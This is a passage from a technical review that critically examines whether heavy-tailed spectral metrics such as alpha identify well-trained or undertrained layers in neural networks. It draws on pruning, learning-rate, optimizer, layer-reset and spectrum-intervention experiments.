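
The closest evidence is an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added noise to Llama-2-7b. The experiment shows that alpha responds to a large disturbance, but not whether alpha can distinguish serious damage from harmless damage. Testing this would require many copies with different amounts of damage and a performance measurement for each. It would also require undamaged models of other designs, to check how often alpha wrongly flags them as damaged.

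Trap counts would probably detect a memory error that turned one weight into an enormous number, since a single extreme value is enough to create a trap. Searching for the largest weight would find the same error with less computation. If the publisher provides a checksum (a short code computed from the original file), comparing it with the checksum of the downloaded copy will reveal almost any accidental change, including one too small to affect the spectrum.

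## Layer scores used to guide pruning and training

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of a large model are undertrained, but they can test a diagnosis by acting on it and seeing whether the model improves. If a high alpha marks a layer that has learned little, deleting more of that layer's weights or training it faster should give a better model than treating all layers alike. Wilson and colleagues cite methods of both kinds when they write that heavy-tail metrics can identify undertrained layers.

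A gain from such a method shows that it treated the layers well, but not why it worked. Suppose deleting weights does the most harm in a network's early layers, for reasons unrelated to how much those layers have learned. Then any score that rises with depth, even the layer's position number, would beat uniform pruning. To credit alpha, a researcher has to compare it with equally uneven allocations from other sources, such as a norm, depth alone, the same alphas shuffled among the layers, or a score that uses data.

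### How AlphaPruning divides up the deletions

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and the share of zeros is the sparsity. Most pruning methods for language models use the same sparsity in every layer. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaPruning*, instead pruned high-alpha layers more, treating each transformer block as one layer. They estimate alpha for each matrix with the Hill estimator, average the values within each block, and set

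sparsity of block i = η [1 − τ + 2τ (αᵢ − α_min) / (α_max − α_min)],

where α_min and α_max are the lowest and highest block averages. The setting τ controls how unequal the sparsities are, and η rescales them so that the whole model loses the intended share of its weights.

Take three blocks of equal size, a target of 70 per cent and τ = 0.2.

| Block | Alpha | Position between lowest and highest | Before rescaling | Sparsity |
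|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 57.9% |
| B | 3 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 65.2% |
| C | 6 | 1 | 1.20 | 86.9% |

The values before rescaling average 0.967, so setting η to 0.70/0.967, or 0.724, makes the three sparsities average 70 per cent. Alphas of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4 would give the same sparsities, because the formula uses only each block's relative position, so the method's success is not evidence for the HT-SR thresholds of 2 and 6.

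A second rule then picks the individual weights to delete. Lu and colleagues used three such rules. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, Wanda also considers the size of the inputs that each weight multiplies, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deletions. Wanda and SparseGPT need sample text, so when either is used, only the step of dividing the pruning among blocks is data-free.

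### AlphaPruning against other allocations

The table shows results for LLaMA-7B with 70 per cent of its weights removed. Accuracy is the average over seven language tasks. Each pair gives the result with Wanda, then with SparseGPT. OWL (Outlier Weighed Layerwise sparsity) is a rival method that runs the model on data to find unusually large activations, then uses them to set each block's sparsity.

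| Basis of the allocation | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 85.77 / 26.30 | 36.73 / 41.52 |
| Spectral norm | 246.84 / 29.01 | 33.15 / 41.14 |
| Frobenius norm | 59.82 / 24.95 | 37.62 / 43.67 |
| Stable rank | 41.24 / 24.91 | 39.74 / 42.97 |
| Entropy of the spectrum | 41.15 / 22.02 | 39.39 / 43.53 |
| Weighted alpha | 27.60 / 20.02 | 43.57 / 43.83 |
| Alpha | 23.86 / 18.54 | 44.42 / 45.48 |
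| OWL | 24.57 / 19.49 | 43.41 / 44.65 |

Alpha gave the best result in every column. It also beat several older allocation rules, the best of which reached a perplexity of 21.34 with SparseGPT. The gain over uniform pruning is large, but the pruned model is still much worse than the original, which has a perplexity of 5.68 and an accuracy of 60.08 per cent.

The advantage held across seven LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Compared with uniform pruning, alpha raised average accuracy by 6.0 points with Wanda and 2.5 with SparseGPT. Its lead over OWL was smaller, at 1.5 and 0.9 points, but OWL's score uses data, while alpha is computed from the weights alone. Lu and colleagues tried four values of τ for each combination of model and pruning rule and reported the best. Uniform pruning has no such setting, so part of the gain over it may come from tuning.

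Alpha's advantage also depends on how much of the model is pruned. On LLaMA-7B at 60 per cent sparsity, OWL did slightly better than alpha with both Wanda and SparseGPT. At 50 per cent with SparseGPT, even uniform pruning did slightly better than alpha, with a perplexity of 7.22 against 7.30. At 80 per cent with Wanda, alpha had a perplexity of 699 against OWL's 1,003, but a model with either value is useless.

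Fine-tuning after pruning removes most of the difference between uniform and alpha-based pruning. Lu and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B to 70 per cent sparsity with SparseGPT, then briefly retrained it. The retraining shrank the gap between the two methods from 7.76 to 0.26 in perplexity, and from 4.0 to 0.5 points in accuracy. A developer who can do some retraining therefore gains little from alpha-based pruning at this sparsity.

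### Depth, direction and the individual matrix

The comparison with norms is less decisive than the table suggests, because Lu and colleagues put every score into the same formula, apparently in the same direction, so that blocks with larger norms lost more weights. The spectral norm did worse than uniform pruning, which suggests that pruning those blocks less might have helped. HT-SR research also gives a reason to try this, since Martin and Hinrichs reported that better models tend to have larger spectral norms.

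Norms also did better in some image models. On DeiT-S, a small vision transformer pruned to 60 per cent, accuracy was 50.5 per cent with uniform pruning, 58.9 with the Frobenius norm and 60.9 with alpha, so the norm achieved about four-fifths of alpha's gain. On the larger ViT-L, the norm did worse than uniform pruning, with 37.5 per cent against 39.5, while alpha reached 55.6.

Depth is a more serious rival explanation. In LLaMA-7B, alpha is lower in the early blocks and higher in the later ones, so AlphaPruning mostly protects the early blocks. OWL does much the same, even though it measures activations. Lu and colleagues also cite two studies that used other measures and found later blocks more redundant. None of the allocations they compare uses depth alone. A direct test would replace each block's alpha in the formula with its position number and tune τ in the same way. If that rule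 did as well, the spectrum would have added nothing beyond depth. The test would also check Lu and colleagues' claim that AlphaPruning beats OWL because it distinguishes more sharply between neighbouring deep blocks.

Their own experiments give another reason to suspect a broad trend over depth. If alpha measured the quality of each matrix, setting sparsity separately for each matrix should work at least as well as setting it per block. At 70 per cent sparsity, it worked much worse. With Wanda, perplexity was 58.71 for separate matrices and 23.86 for whole blocks. With SparseGPT, the values were 25.10 and 18.54, and the separate allocation barely improved on uniform pruning.

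Differences in matrix shape, which bias alpha, may explain part of this result. Averaging over a block largely cancels that bias, because every block contains the same set of shapes. Separate allocation did better below 50 per cent sparsity. A mixed scheme that set a sparsity for each block and then adjusted it for each matrix was slightly better than blocks alone. The alphas of individual matrices therefore seem to contain some useful information, but much less than the block averages.

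Lu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and pruned them in both directions. Pruning the low-alpha layers less beat uniform pruning, while pruning them more did worse than uniform pruning. This rules out the idea that any uneven pruning helps, and it shows that alpha correctly indicated which layers to prune less in these networks. But reversing the alphas also reverses any trend with depth, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of alpha from that of depth. Shuffling the alphas would not fully separate them either, because it destroys both patterns. Allocating pruning by depth alone is therefore the more informative control.

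### TempBalance

*Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea during training. Its method, TempBalance, recalculates each layer's alpha once per epoch and uses it to set that layer's learning rate. The layer with the lowest alpha typically gets half the base rate, the layer with the highest gets one and a half times the base rate, and the others get rates in between, in proportion to their alphas. If the three blocks in the pruning example were layers, their learning-rate multipliers would be 0.5, 0.75 and 1.5.

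Those multipliers average 0.92 rather than 1 because TempBalance has no equivalent of η. The method can therefore change the total amount of training as well as how it is divided among layers. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by tuning the base learning rate for both their method and ordinary training.

The experiments covered three families of image classifiers (ResNet, VGG and WideResNet) and four datasets, with five random seeds for each setting. TempBalance was more accurate than stochastic gradient descent with a standard declining learning rate in every setting. It was also more accurate than training with a penalty on the spectral norm in all but two settings, VGG19 and ResNet34 on CIFAR-100. Combining TempBalance with the penalty gave the best results overall. Calculating the alphas added only about 6 per cent to the training time for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

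Zhou and colleagues ran two of the relevant controls. Replacing alpha in the formula with the spectral norm or weighted alpha lowered accuracy. TempBalance also beat LARS, which sets each layer's learning rate from the ratio of its weight norm to its gradient norm, and so depends on the training data. But LARS was designed for training with very large batches, so it may be a weak baseline here. Neither control tests whether a fixed schedule based on depth, or the same learning rates shuffled among layers, would work as well.

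The final alphas are weaker evidence. They were closer together and nearer to 2 under TempBalance, which Zhou and colleagues present as a sign that the method controls the spectra. This result shows that learning rates affect alpha, but the smaller spread could be a result of better training rather than its cause.

Zhou and colleagues describe layers with relatively low alphas as overtrained and slow their training, whereas Lu and colleagues describe such layers as well trained and prune them less. Both treatments might be sensible, since a layer can be valuable and also need little further training. But the success of both methods does not show which description is correct.

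### A heavy-tailed correction to Muon

Mason-Williams and colleagues note that other researchers have used alpha to set each layer's weight decay, decide when to stop training, and choose which layers to fine-tune. A more recent method uses HT-SR without measuring alpha during training. It modifies Muon, an optimizer used to train large language models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.

For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients. Before updating the weights, it sets all the singular values of this average to about 1, so strong and weak directions contribute equally. *HTMuon* (Pang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead raises each singular value to the power p = 0.125. Singular values of 100 and 1 become 1.78 and 1, so the stronger direction keeps a modest advantage. Setting p = 0 gives Muon, and p = 1 gives ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

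The power p also determines the tail of the update's eigenvalue distribution. If the k-th singular value of the averaged gradient is proportional to 1/k, the update's eigenvalues have an alpha of 1 + 1/(2p). Alpha is 5 for p = 0.125 and 1.5 for p = 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0.

On LLaMA models with 60 million, 135 million, 350 million and 1 billion parameters, HTMuon lowered perplexity by 0.92, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.16 compared with Muon. For the largest model, Pang and colleagues applied the correction only at every fifth step to save time. Training the smallest model took 2.46 hours with the exact version of HTMuon, compared with 0.67 hours with Muon. A faster approximation, applied at every fifth step, took 0.71 hours and lowered perplexity from 28.84 to 28.50.

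HTMuon uses the same p for every layer, so its success does not test whether alpha can identify a bad layer. It could at most support the broader claim that heavier tails improve a model. Most layers trained with HTMuon had lower alphas than those trained with Muon, but the layers of the LLaMA models also had smaller spectral and Frobenius norms, so the older norm-based theory could also explain the improvement.

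As a control, Pang and colleagues replaced the singular values of each update with a fixed heavy-tailed sequence (1, 2^(−0.25), 3^(−0.25) and so on). This lowered perplexity by 0.28 on the smallest model and 0.58 on the next smallest, about 30 and 60 per cent of HTMuon's gain. A preset tail therefore produced part of the improvement, and the rest depended on the actual sizes of the singular values.

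But even the preset version gave the largest steps to the strongest directions. Pang and colleagues suggest that weak directions contain mostly noise. If so, reducing their influence would help regardless of what happened to the tails of the weights. Assigning the same step sizes to the directions in random order would test this, because the update would have an equally heavy tail without favouring the strong directions.

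Heavier-tailed updates were not always better, either. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet50 reached 78.57 per cent accuracy with ordinary momentum, 79.85 with Muon and 80.16 with HTMuon. Momentum leaves the singular values unchanged, so its updates had the heaviest tail of the three, but it gave the lowest accuracy. Any benefit from a heavier tail must therefore stop somewhere between p = 0.125 (HTMuon) and p = 1 (momentum).

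### What the gains imply about layer quality

The results for these methods come from overlapping teams. Yaoqing Yang is an author of all three papers, Michael Mahoney of the first two, and Charles Martin of the one on TempBalance. Independent reruns would therefore be useful, especially because the developers chose settings such as τ and p after seeing how well they worked. Mason-Williams and colleagues independently criticize these applications, but they base their criticism on experiments with alpha itself.

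Tolerance to pruning would be an imperfect measure of how well a layer has been trained even if other groups reproduced every gain. A layer may tolerate pruning because other layers can perform the same function, and the same may be true of robust layers that tolerate resetting.

Lu and colleagues also tested low-rank approximation, which simplifies a matrix by discarding its smallest singular values. On LLaMA-7B it worked better when they compressed the low-alpha layers more, the opposite of the rule for pruning. This may be because a few directions tend to dominate low-alpha layers, so the discarded values account for little of the matrix. For example, if a layer has singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, removing two of the smallest takes away about 2 per cent of its squared Frobenius norm. If all four values are equal, removing two takes away half. Alpha therefore helps predict how much damage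 a particular operation will do, but a layer's supposed quality alone does not determine the best way to treat it.

AlphaPruning is good evidence that block-averaged alpha is useful for heavy pruning without retraining, where it worked better than the norms tested. Its results are only weak evidence that high-alpha blocks are undertrained. TempBalance comes closer to testing that claim, because an undertrained layer should benefit from a higher learning rate, but it adjusts the rates of all the layers at once. A more direct test would train one block further with the rest of the model frozen, and repeat this for every block. If alpha identifies undertraining, training the blocks with the highest alphas should improve the model most, even among blocks at similar depths.

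## Interventions that change the spectrum but not the function

AlphaPruning and TempBalance use a layer's score to decide how to treat the layer. A researcher can also alter a layer to change its score, then check whether the network still performs its task. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same test accuracy, so a difference between their scores cannot reflect a difference in accuracy.

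### Exact symmetries

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) built such pairs in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to criticise another supposed sign of quality, the flatness of the training loss around the final weights. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number b multiplies its output by b, so the rescaling of neighbouring layers described earlier leaves the network's output unchanged. However, it can make the loss far steeper in some directions. They proved that any solution with some curvature has equivalents with arbitrarily large curvature.

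Mason-Williams and colleagues, who use the same rescaling to argue against norm-based scores, add that averaging over layers does not solve the problem. That is true of plain norms but not, as noted earlier, of log norms. It is usually true of weighted alpha, the score that did best in the early surveys. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 raises the log of the largest eigenvalue by 2 in the first layer and lowers it by 2 in the second. If the layers' alphas are 2 and 4, their weighted alphas change by +4 and −8, and the average falls by 2. The changes cancel only if the two alphas are equal, so rescaling can otherwise give the average almost any value without changing the network's behaviour.

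Alpha stays the same when the whole layer shares one factor. But ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so each neuron can have its own positive factor, which can change the shape of the spectrum. Let the first weight matrix W₁ be the 2 by 2 identity and let D be the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1. Replacing W₁ with DW₁ and the next matrix W₂ with W₂D⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every x, because ReLU(DW₁x) = D·ReLU(W₁x) and D⁻¹ cancels D. The eigenvalues of the first layer's WᵀW change from (1, 1) to (100, 1), and its stable rank falls from 2 to 1.01.

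Rescaling neurons in this way can give any spectrum to a layer whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. With five neurons, factors of about 1.10, 1.22, 1.41, 1.73 and 2.45 would turn five equal eigenvalues into 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, the tail from the earlier fitting example, where alpha was 2.20. Dinh and colleagues scale whole layers, but the extension to individual neurons follows directly from the property they use.

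Most transformers use smoother activation functions than ReLU, and the rescaling symmetry is not exact for these functions. But their attention layers can be rescaled in a similar way. In the usual design, the query and key matrices, which determine how much each word draws on the others, affect the output only through their product. Multiplying one by 10 and dividing the other by 10 therefore leaves the output unchanged.

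A defender of alpha can reply that ordinary training may never reach such points. Dinh and colleagues grant that, among the solutions standard training finds, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. The reply also has some mathematical support. Rescaling a neuron does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the sum of a neuron's squared incoming weights and the sum of its squared outgoing weights therefore change by the same amount. A neuron that starts with weights of ordinary size cannot end up with huge incoming weights and tiny outgoing ones. Larger steps and optimizers such as Adam weaken this rule, but weight decay also discourages this imbalance, because it favours the scaling with the smallest sum of squared weights.

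Software can produce weights that compute the same function but have different spectra, even if training does not. Many image classifiers follow each convolution with batch normalization, which brings every channel to a standard scale and then multiplies it by a learned factor. Engineers often merge this step into the convolution before they deploy a model, which multiplies each filter by its own factor. The merged model makes the same predictions, apart from rounding, but its layers have different spectra and may have different alphas. A publisher could also choose the factors to make a ReLU network look well trained. These rescaling symmetries therefore matter most to users who receive a model from an unknown source.

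### Robust and critical layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, introduced two ways to reset a layer of a trained network without further training. Re-initialisation restores the layer's initial weights, and re-randomisation draws new random ones. Such resets can change a layer drastically and still leave the network's accuracy almost intact.

In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, trained on MNIST, replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to its initial weights did serious harm only in the first layer. The upper layers were more robust in wider networks and less robust on harder tasks. In VGG, the critical layers were near the input, while in ResNets they were spread through the network.

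Many ResNet blocks could also be re-randomised with little loss of accuracy. A ResNet adds each block's output to its input through a skip connection, and Zhang, Bengio and Singer suggest that this connection may dominate the block's own contribution. When they re-initialised single blocks of a ResNet152, excluding the first block of each stage, the average error rose only from 8.54 to 8.74 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 31.74 to 32.42 per cent on ImageNet. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) reports the same pattern in speech recognition. Larger models had more robust layers, and robust and critical layers became clearly distinct only late in training.

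In the MNIST network, a layer's robustness to re-initialisation had no obvious relation to how far its weights had moved from their initial values, so even an exact measure of that distance would not have identified the robust layers.

A layer can be robust to resetting and still be useful. In a network with five hidden layers, resetting any single layer above the first to its initial values left the network working, but resetting all of them together broke it. Resetting alternate layers worked much better. Evidently, the network could compensate for the loss of any one upper layer as long as enough of the others remained.

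### Resetting layers and measuring alpha

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether alpha tracks performance by re-initialising one layer at a time in their 100 MNIST networks. Each network had five hidden layers of 512 units, and the networks' average accuracy before re-initialisation was 96.8 per cent. The table gives the average results, and its fourth column shows how often the re-initialised network gave the same answer as the original.

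| Layer | Alpha after training | Accuracy lost by re-initialising (points) | Same answer as original | Accuracy lost by re-randomising (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC1 | 4.82 | 39.9 | 57% | 86.9 |
| FC2 | 4.21 | 6.3 | 92% | 86.7 |
| FC3 | 4.13 | 1.9 | 96% | 86.6 |
| FC4 | 4.14 | 1.4 | 97% | 87.4 |
| FC5 | 4.19 | 1.7 | 96% | 87.0 |
| FC6 (output) | 3.79 | 7.0 | 91% | 86.8 |

Re-initialising any of the layers from FC3 to FC5 lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, but it moved many of their alphas far outside the range from 2 to 6. Re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to chance, yet some of the re-randomised layers had alphas near 5. Averaged over the layers, Spearman's rho between the reset layer's alpha and the network's accuracy was −0.05, and Kendall's tau was −0.04. Six other scores, including weighted alpha, the spectral norm and stable rank, also had almost no correlation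 with accuracy.

The average alpha of the whole network does not distinguish the two resets either. A random 512 by 512 matrix has an alpha of about 11 on average, so resetting FC4 in either way would raise the network's average from about 4.2 to about 5.4, which is within the recommended range. Yet the re-initialised network has an accuracy of about 95 per cent and the re-randomised one about 9 per cent.

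For larger models, Mason-Williams and colleagues used public networks whose starting weights had not been released, so they could only re-randomise the layers, ten times each. Spearman's rho between alpha and performance was 0.01 for ResNet34, −0.04 for the vision transformer (ViT) and GPT2, and −0.13 for GPT2-Large.

The models differed greatly in how well they tolerated re-randomised weights. Re-randomising the matrix that produces the queries, keys and values in one ViT block reduced average accuracy only from 79.1 to 77.8 per cent, although the new matrices had an average alpha of 18. In ResNet34, re-randomising the first convolution of a block reduced average accuracy from 73.3 to 2.5 per cent.

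Mason-Williams and colleagues also treated alpha as a pass-or-fail test. A reset layer passed if its alpha lay between 2 and 6, and the network counted as having kept its performance if its accuracy stayed within 10 per cent of the original. Their published table seems to have swapped the labels for precision and true-positive rate. It lists the true-positive rate for Pythia-1B as undefined because no layer passed, but precision is the measure that is undefined in that case. The table below corrects for this, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

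| Model | Resets with alpha from 2 to 6 | Kept performance, alpha in range | Kept performance, alpha out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST networks | about 180 of 1,200 | 44% | 39% |
| ResNet34 | 25 of 370 | 0% | 2% |
| ViT | 12 of 500 | 100% | 84% |
| GPT2 | 7 of 490 | 71% | 90% |
| GPT2-Large | 8 of 1,450 | 88% | 97% |
| Pythia-1B | 0 of 128 | – | 80% |

Having a layer's alpha in the recommended range hardly changed the chance that the network still worked. In both GPT2 models, the chance was slightly lower for layers in the range, though only 15 layers across the two models were in it.

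### What a reset can test

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that these scores are unrelated to performance or training. Their results support the claim about performance better than the claim about training. The following objections are inferences from their data and experimental design, not findings they report.

Part of the null result was unavoidable. A layer's starting values and a fresh random draw come from the same distribution, so their spectra look alike, and no score computed from that layer alone could distinguish them, even if it used every weight. Re-initialising the layer to its starting values does less harm than using a fresh draw because the other layers trained alongside a layer that began from those values and can still use much of its output.

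Another experiment supports this explanation. Mason-Williams and colleagues gave the fresh random weights the signs of the original starting weights, which made the layer's output more like the trained layer's and raised accuracy. They also measured how often neurons in the reset and original layers disagreed about whether to activate on test images. This disagreement correlated negatively with accuracy, with an average Spearman's rho of −0.78 across layers. The measure requires both data and the original layer, so it cannot replace alpha for someone who has only a single finished model. But it shows that alpha misses how a layer fits with its neighbours, which no score that examines layers separately can capture.

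A high alpha on a reset layer may also be correct. The layer's weights are random, and in HT-SR an alpha above 6 marks a layer as undertrained, meaning that its weights look close to random. Of 10,000 random 512 by 512 matrices, 83 per cent had an alpha above 6, and the lowest alpha was 3.5. In the trained MNIST networks, the alphas of the square layers had a mean near 4.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.4, so an alpha above 6 must have been very rare. Alpha is therefore quite good at detecting fully random layers of this kind, with a hit rate of 83 per cent and almost no false alarms.

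Alpha fell outside the recommended range for about 94 per cent of random versions of one ResNet34 convolution and 92 per cent of random versions of a 768 by 768 matrix from ViT. For the three small convolutions that ResNet34 uses to match the sizes of successive stages, 43 per cent of the random draws had an alpha within the range and so went undetected. False alarms, in which a trained layer's alpha is outside the range, are also more likely in some larger models. The alphas of ViT's trained layers have a mean of 4.3 and a standard deviation of about 1.6, so some of them probably exceed 6.

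A completely random layer is the easiest case to detect, though, and users will rarely meet one. It would be more useful to know whether alpha can identify a partly trained layer. Zhang, Bengio and Singer saved their networks after every epoch and also reset layers to these intermediate states. Measuring alpha in the same states would show whether it falls steadily as a layer trains, and when it drops below 6.

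The near-zero correlations are little evidence on this question, because they compare random layers with one another. The random 512 by 512 matrices all came from the same distribution, yet their alphas ranged from 3.5 to 57. That spread comes from chance variation and noise in the fit, so it cannot predict anything. Trained networks might still differ in alpha for reasons related to their accuracy, as the contest models did at fixed depth.

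Resets also preserve function only approximately. Re-initialising FC3, FC4 or FC5 raised the test loss by 0.30 to 0.36, so the typical probability given to the correct digit fell by 26 to 30 per cent, although the network usually still chose that digit. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared the outputs directly and found that accuracy was a good guide to whether the predictions had changed. This supports calling the original and reset networks similar, but they aren't equivalent in the way that two rescaled ReLU networks are.

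A fairer test of alpha as a guide to important layers would use the alphas of the intact trained layers. In the MNIST networks, FC1 had the highest alpha, which would suggest it was the most dispensable layer, but it was by far the most critical under re-initialisation. However, FC1 is also the only hidden layer that is not square (784 inputs and 512 outputs), and the aspect-ratio bias may have raised its alpha. FC3, FC4 and FC5 have nearly equal alphas and are about equally robust, so they add little to the comparison.

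The most damaging result for practical use is that some re-randomised layers passed. About one random 512 by 512 matrix in six had an alpha between 2 and 6. If such a matrix replaced a trained layer, the network would get about 10 per cent of the digits right, but every hidden layer would still have an alpha in that range. Good alphas throughout a network therefore don't show that it works.

### Training with a chosen spectrum

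Mason-Williams and colleagues also fixed the spectrum before training, whereas resets alter a network afterwards. They wrote each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, held the singular values in Σ fixed, and trained only the directions in U and V. They trained ten MNIST networks with alphas of 2 to 6, ten with alphas of 10 to 12, and ten with alphas of 18 to 20. All three groups reached about 90 per cent accuracy, with no statistically significant differences between them, compared with 96.8 per cent for ordinary training.

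The experiment shows that a network can learn equally well whether its fitted alphas are inside or outside the recommended range. But it is a weak test of heavy tails, because the fixed singular values all came from random initialisations. Mason-Williams and colleagues selected values whose fitted alpha lay in the desired range, and for random matrices of one shape, alpha varies largely by chance. The networks with alphas inside the recommended range therefore did not have the spectra of trained networks with the same alphas. A stronger test would copy the singular values of successful trained networks into new networks, randomise the directions, and train only the directions. If a heavy tail helps learning, these networks should do better than networks with random spectra.

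Holding the spectrum fixed also restricts training in other ways, so the loss of nearly 7 points does not prove that the spectrum has to change either. In a second set of experiments, which addresses this more directly, Mason-Williams and colleagues started every singular value at 1 and varied which parts of the matrices could train. Each row of the table is an average over ten networks after 30 epochs.

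| Parts that could train | Test accuracy | Average alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values only | 37.2% | 10.2 |
| U only | 93.2% | about 100,000 |
| V only | 94.9% | about 100,000 |
| U and V | 95.5% | about 100,000 |
| U and singular values | 96.5% | 26.2 |
| V and singular values | 97.4% | 33.3 |
| All three | 97.5% | 34.5 |

The alpha values near 100,000 are meaningless as exponents. All the eigenvalues in those networks are 1 apart from rounding, so the formula for alpha divides by an average logarithm that is almost zero. A network whose spectra never changed reached 95.5 per cent accuracy, only 2 points less than full training, while one that could change only its spectra reached 37.2 per cent. Most of the learning in this task therefore happened in the directions, which alpha does not measure.

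The best network in the table was fully trained and had an average alpha of 34.5, far above the threshold that marks a network as undertrained. Unlike the rescaled networks, it was produced by training, so defenders of alpha cannot dismiss its weights as ones that training never reaches. Its initial weights were random orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all equal, and deep-learning libraries offer these as a standard initialization.

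During the full training run, alpha fell as predicted, from 249 after the first epoch to 34.5 at the end, while accuracy rose from 90.1 to 97.5 per cent. Across the four kinds of network whose singular values could train, however, the more accurate networks had higher alphas. A falling alpha may therefore be a useful sign within one run, even if its level is useless for comparing runs that differ in design.

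The dependence on starting weights also appeared when Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 410 networks with artificial initial spectra, ranging from completely flat to a single non-zero singular value. Networks that started with an average alpha between 1 and 3 failed to learn and kept roughly the same alpha. Networks that started above 6 learned, and their alphas fell towards the recommended range, though some good networks finished above it. The standard initialisation led to final alphas between 2 and 6.

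Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore suggest that trained models tend to share this range partly because developers use similar starting weights and partly because SGD has a regularizing effect. The point about SGD is close to Martin and Mahoney's account of self-regularization, but the two groups disagree about whether the resulting alpha carries any information about generalization.

### Removing the strongest directions

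SETOL assumes that the upper tail of a layer's spectrum contains what the layer has learned. If so, removing the tail should do unusual harm. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues tested this in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), using four language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They set the largest 1 per cent of the singular values in selected layers to zero, which removed two directions from an attention head with 128.

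The table shows the effect on Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MMLU is the broad knowledge test mentioned earlier, here with written-out reasoning. The last row shows the effect of random edits matched to the real ones.

| Edited matrices | GSM8K, points lost | MMLU, points lost | Rise in WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 25.1 | 13.8 | 0.10 |
| Value and output | 14.7 | 7.5 | 0.08 |
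| Feed-forward layers | 17.2 | 15.6 | 0.14 |
| All of these | 32.4 | 25.1 | 0.22 |
| Matched random edits | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

Removing two directions from each query and key matrix reduced the GSM8K score from 57.8 to 32.7 per cent. The edited model attended less to the relevant words and more often assigned a value to the wrong person or variable. In all 20 comparisons, covering four models and five reasoning tests, removing the learned directions did more damage than the average of five random edits with matched spectra. The difference was statistically significant in 18 of them.

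The size of the change alone does not seem to explain the damage. A few large singular values account for much of a matrix's squared Frobenius norm, but random edits that removed the same amount of squared norm did far less harm. So did edits that matched the effect on the size of the model's internal signals. The learned orientation of the leading directions therefore matters as well as their strength, and alpha can reflect only their strength.

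The experiment does not test whether a low alpha identifies the layers where removal does the most harm. Shihab and colleagues chose layers with a fitted alpha below 2.5 and a large contrast between their strongest and weakest directions, but did not compare them with high-alpha layers of the same models.

A separate study tracked the power-law exponent during training in 12 small networks learning modular arithmetic. The exponent completed 80 per cent of its eventual change a median of 290 updates before accuracy did. A simpler measure, of how far a few directions dominate the spectrum, led accuracy by a median of 360 updates, and the margins of error overlapped. The spectrum may therefore give early warning of an improvement in accuracy, but the power-law fit had no clear advantage over the simpler measure.

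The evidence that resets preserve function is stronger for the image classifiers, where the test covers the whole task, than for the language models. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT2, GPT2-Large and Pythia-1B had kept their function by measuring how well they predicted words in WikiText. But in Llama, an edit that raised WikiText perplexity by only 0.10 removed more than 40 per cent of the GSM8K score. The older models are much weaker at reasoning, so GSM8K would reveal little about them, but re-randomising a layer could still have damaged abilities that ordinary text prediction hardly uses.
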